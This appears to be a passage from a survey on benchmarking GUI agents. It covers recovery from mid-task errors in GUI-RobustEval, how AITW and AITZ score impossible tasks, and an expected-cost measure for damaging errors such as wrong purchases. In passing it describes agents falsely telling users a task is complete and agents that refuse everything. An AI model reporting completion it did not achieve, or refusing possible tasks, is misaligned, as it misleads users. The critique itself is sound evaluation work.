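A fairer test of recovery gives every agent the same mistake to deal with. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a test for desktop computers, GUI-RobustEval, in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They collected 1,500 failed attempts by existing agents, had experts find the action that caused each failure, and made 1,216 test cases from the results. In each case, software replays a failed attempt up to a chosen point, and the agent under test must then finish the task.

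The chosen point can be up to five steps after the original mistake. In the table, "noticed" is the share of cases in which the agent recognised the error as soon as it took over.

| Agent | 0 steps later | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
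| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

All five agents did worse the longer a mistake had gone uncorrected. As the delay grows, the computer gets further from the state it should be in, and the history contains more actions based on a wrong assumption. Mistakes in planning, or in judging how much of the task was done, were harder to repair than a misplaced click.

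An agent can also detect a mistake without being able to fix it. GPT-5.1 detected about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a model that locates elements on the screen, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B.

The paper describes the first column in two ways. In one, the agent takes over immediately after the mistake, and in the other, all the earlier steps are correct. If the second description is right, the first column is each agent's normal success rate, and the first test of recovery is one step later. The decline from one step to five would be the same in either case.

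Bu and colleagues trained their own model, RoTS-32B, partly on examples of recovery. On OSWorld it completed 47.4% of tasks on average and 33.8% in all four runs, and they present the small gap as a sign of robustness. But the ratio between the two scores was almost the same for Qwen3-VL-Plus, which completed 35.2% on average and 24.5% in all four runs. The training seems to have made RoTS-32B more capable, but there is weaker evidence that it also made the model more consistent.

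### Impossible tasks in AITW

Sometimes an agent should report that it can't do what the user asked, and AITW is the only one of the four datasets with a separate action for this. Rawles and colleagues told the contractors to declare a task impossible if the instruction was invalid or the phone could not carry it out, for example if the instruction was to show starred emails and the phone had no internet connection. If the requested state already existed, such as Wi-Fi already being off, the contractors marked the task as complete.

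A step average gives little weight to the final decision about whether a task is complete or impossible. Suppose a demonstrator opens an email app and tries its menus, finds after four actions that there is no connection, and then declares the task impossible. An agent that copies those four actions but declares the task complete gets four of five steps right, or 80%, even though it has told the user something false. AITW's complete score would count the episode as a failure, but it would not distinguish this error from a misplaced tap.

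Never refusing an impossible task would barely lower an agent's score across the whole dataset. If one episode in 50 were impossible (an invented figure) and episodes averaged eight steps, the decision to refuse would be one step in 400, so the agent would lose only 0.25 points. Auto-UI had no way to declare a task impossible and still matched 74% of AITW's actions.

AITZ makes the distinction even harder to see by combining "complete" and "impossible" into one "stop" action. Its annotators also kept only episodes with completed tasks, so it probably contains few impossible requests.

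A useful test would report how often the agent refuses impossible requests and, separately, how often it wrongly refuses possible ones. Without the second rate, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. ScreenQA includes unanswerable questions, so it could provide similar rates for reading a screen.

### A wrong purchase and a harmless detour

Step accuracy also counts every error equally. Opening the wrong menu and closing it again wastes a few seconds, while buying the wrong phone may cost the user hundreds of dollars, but AITW, AITZ and Mind2Web count each wrong tap as one incorrect step. A live test might still pass an agent that opened the wrong menu, but it would give an agent that bought the wrong phone the same zero as one that stopped without buying anything. GraceBench's measure of steps off the path has this limitation too, since it records that an agent left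 the path but not what damage it did there.

A measure that reflected the harm would multiply the probability of each kind of error by its cost:

$$\text{expected cost per task} = \sum_i P(\text{error } i) \times \text{cost of error } i.$$

Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks, always by stopping to ask for help, which costs the user the equivalent of $1. Another fails only 2%, but half of those failures are wrong purchases that cost $100 each, and the other half cost $1 each. The second agent has the higher success rate, 98% to 90%, but its errors cost an average of $1.01 per task, compared with $0.10 for the first.

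Researchers have little data for such a calculation because they rightly avoid letting agents do real damage. GraceBench stops short of payments, orders and changes to permissions, and Mind2Web's workers recorded bookings with clicks that the software never carried out. A simulated shop could supply the data safely, but it would need many trials. An agent that made 506 simulated purchases without a mistake might still get up to six orders in every thousand wrong.
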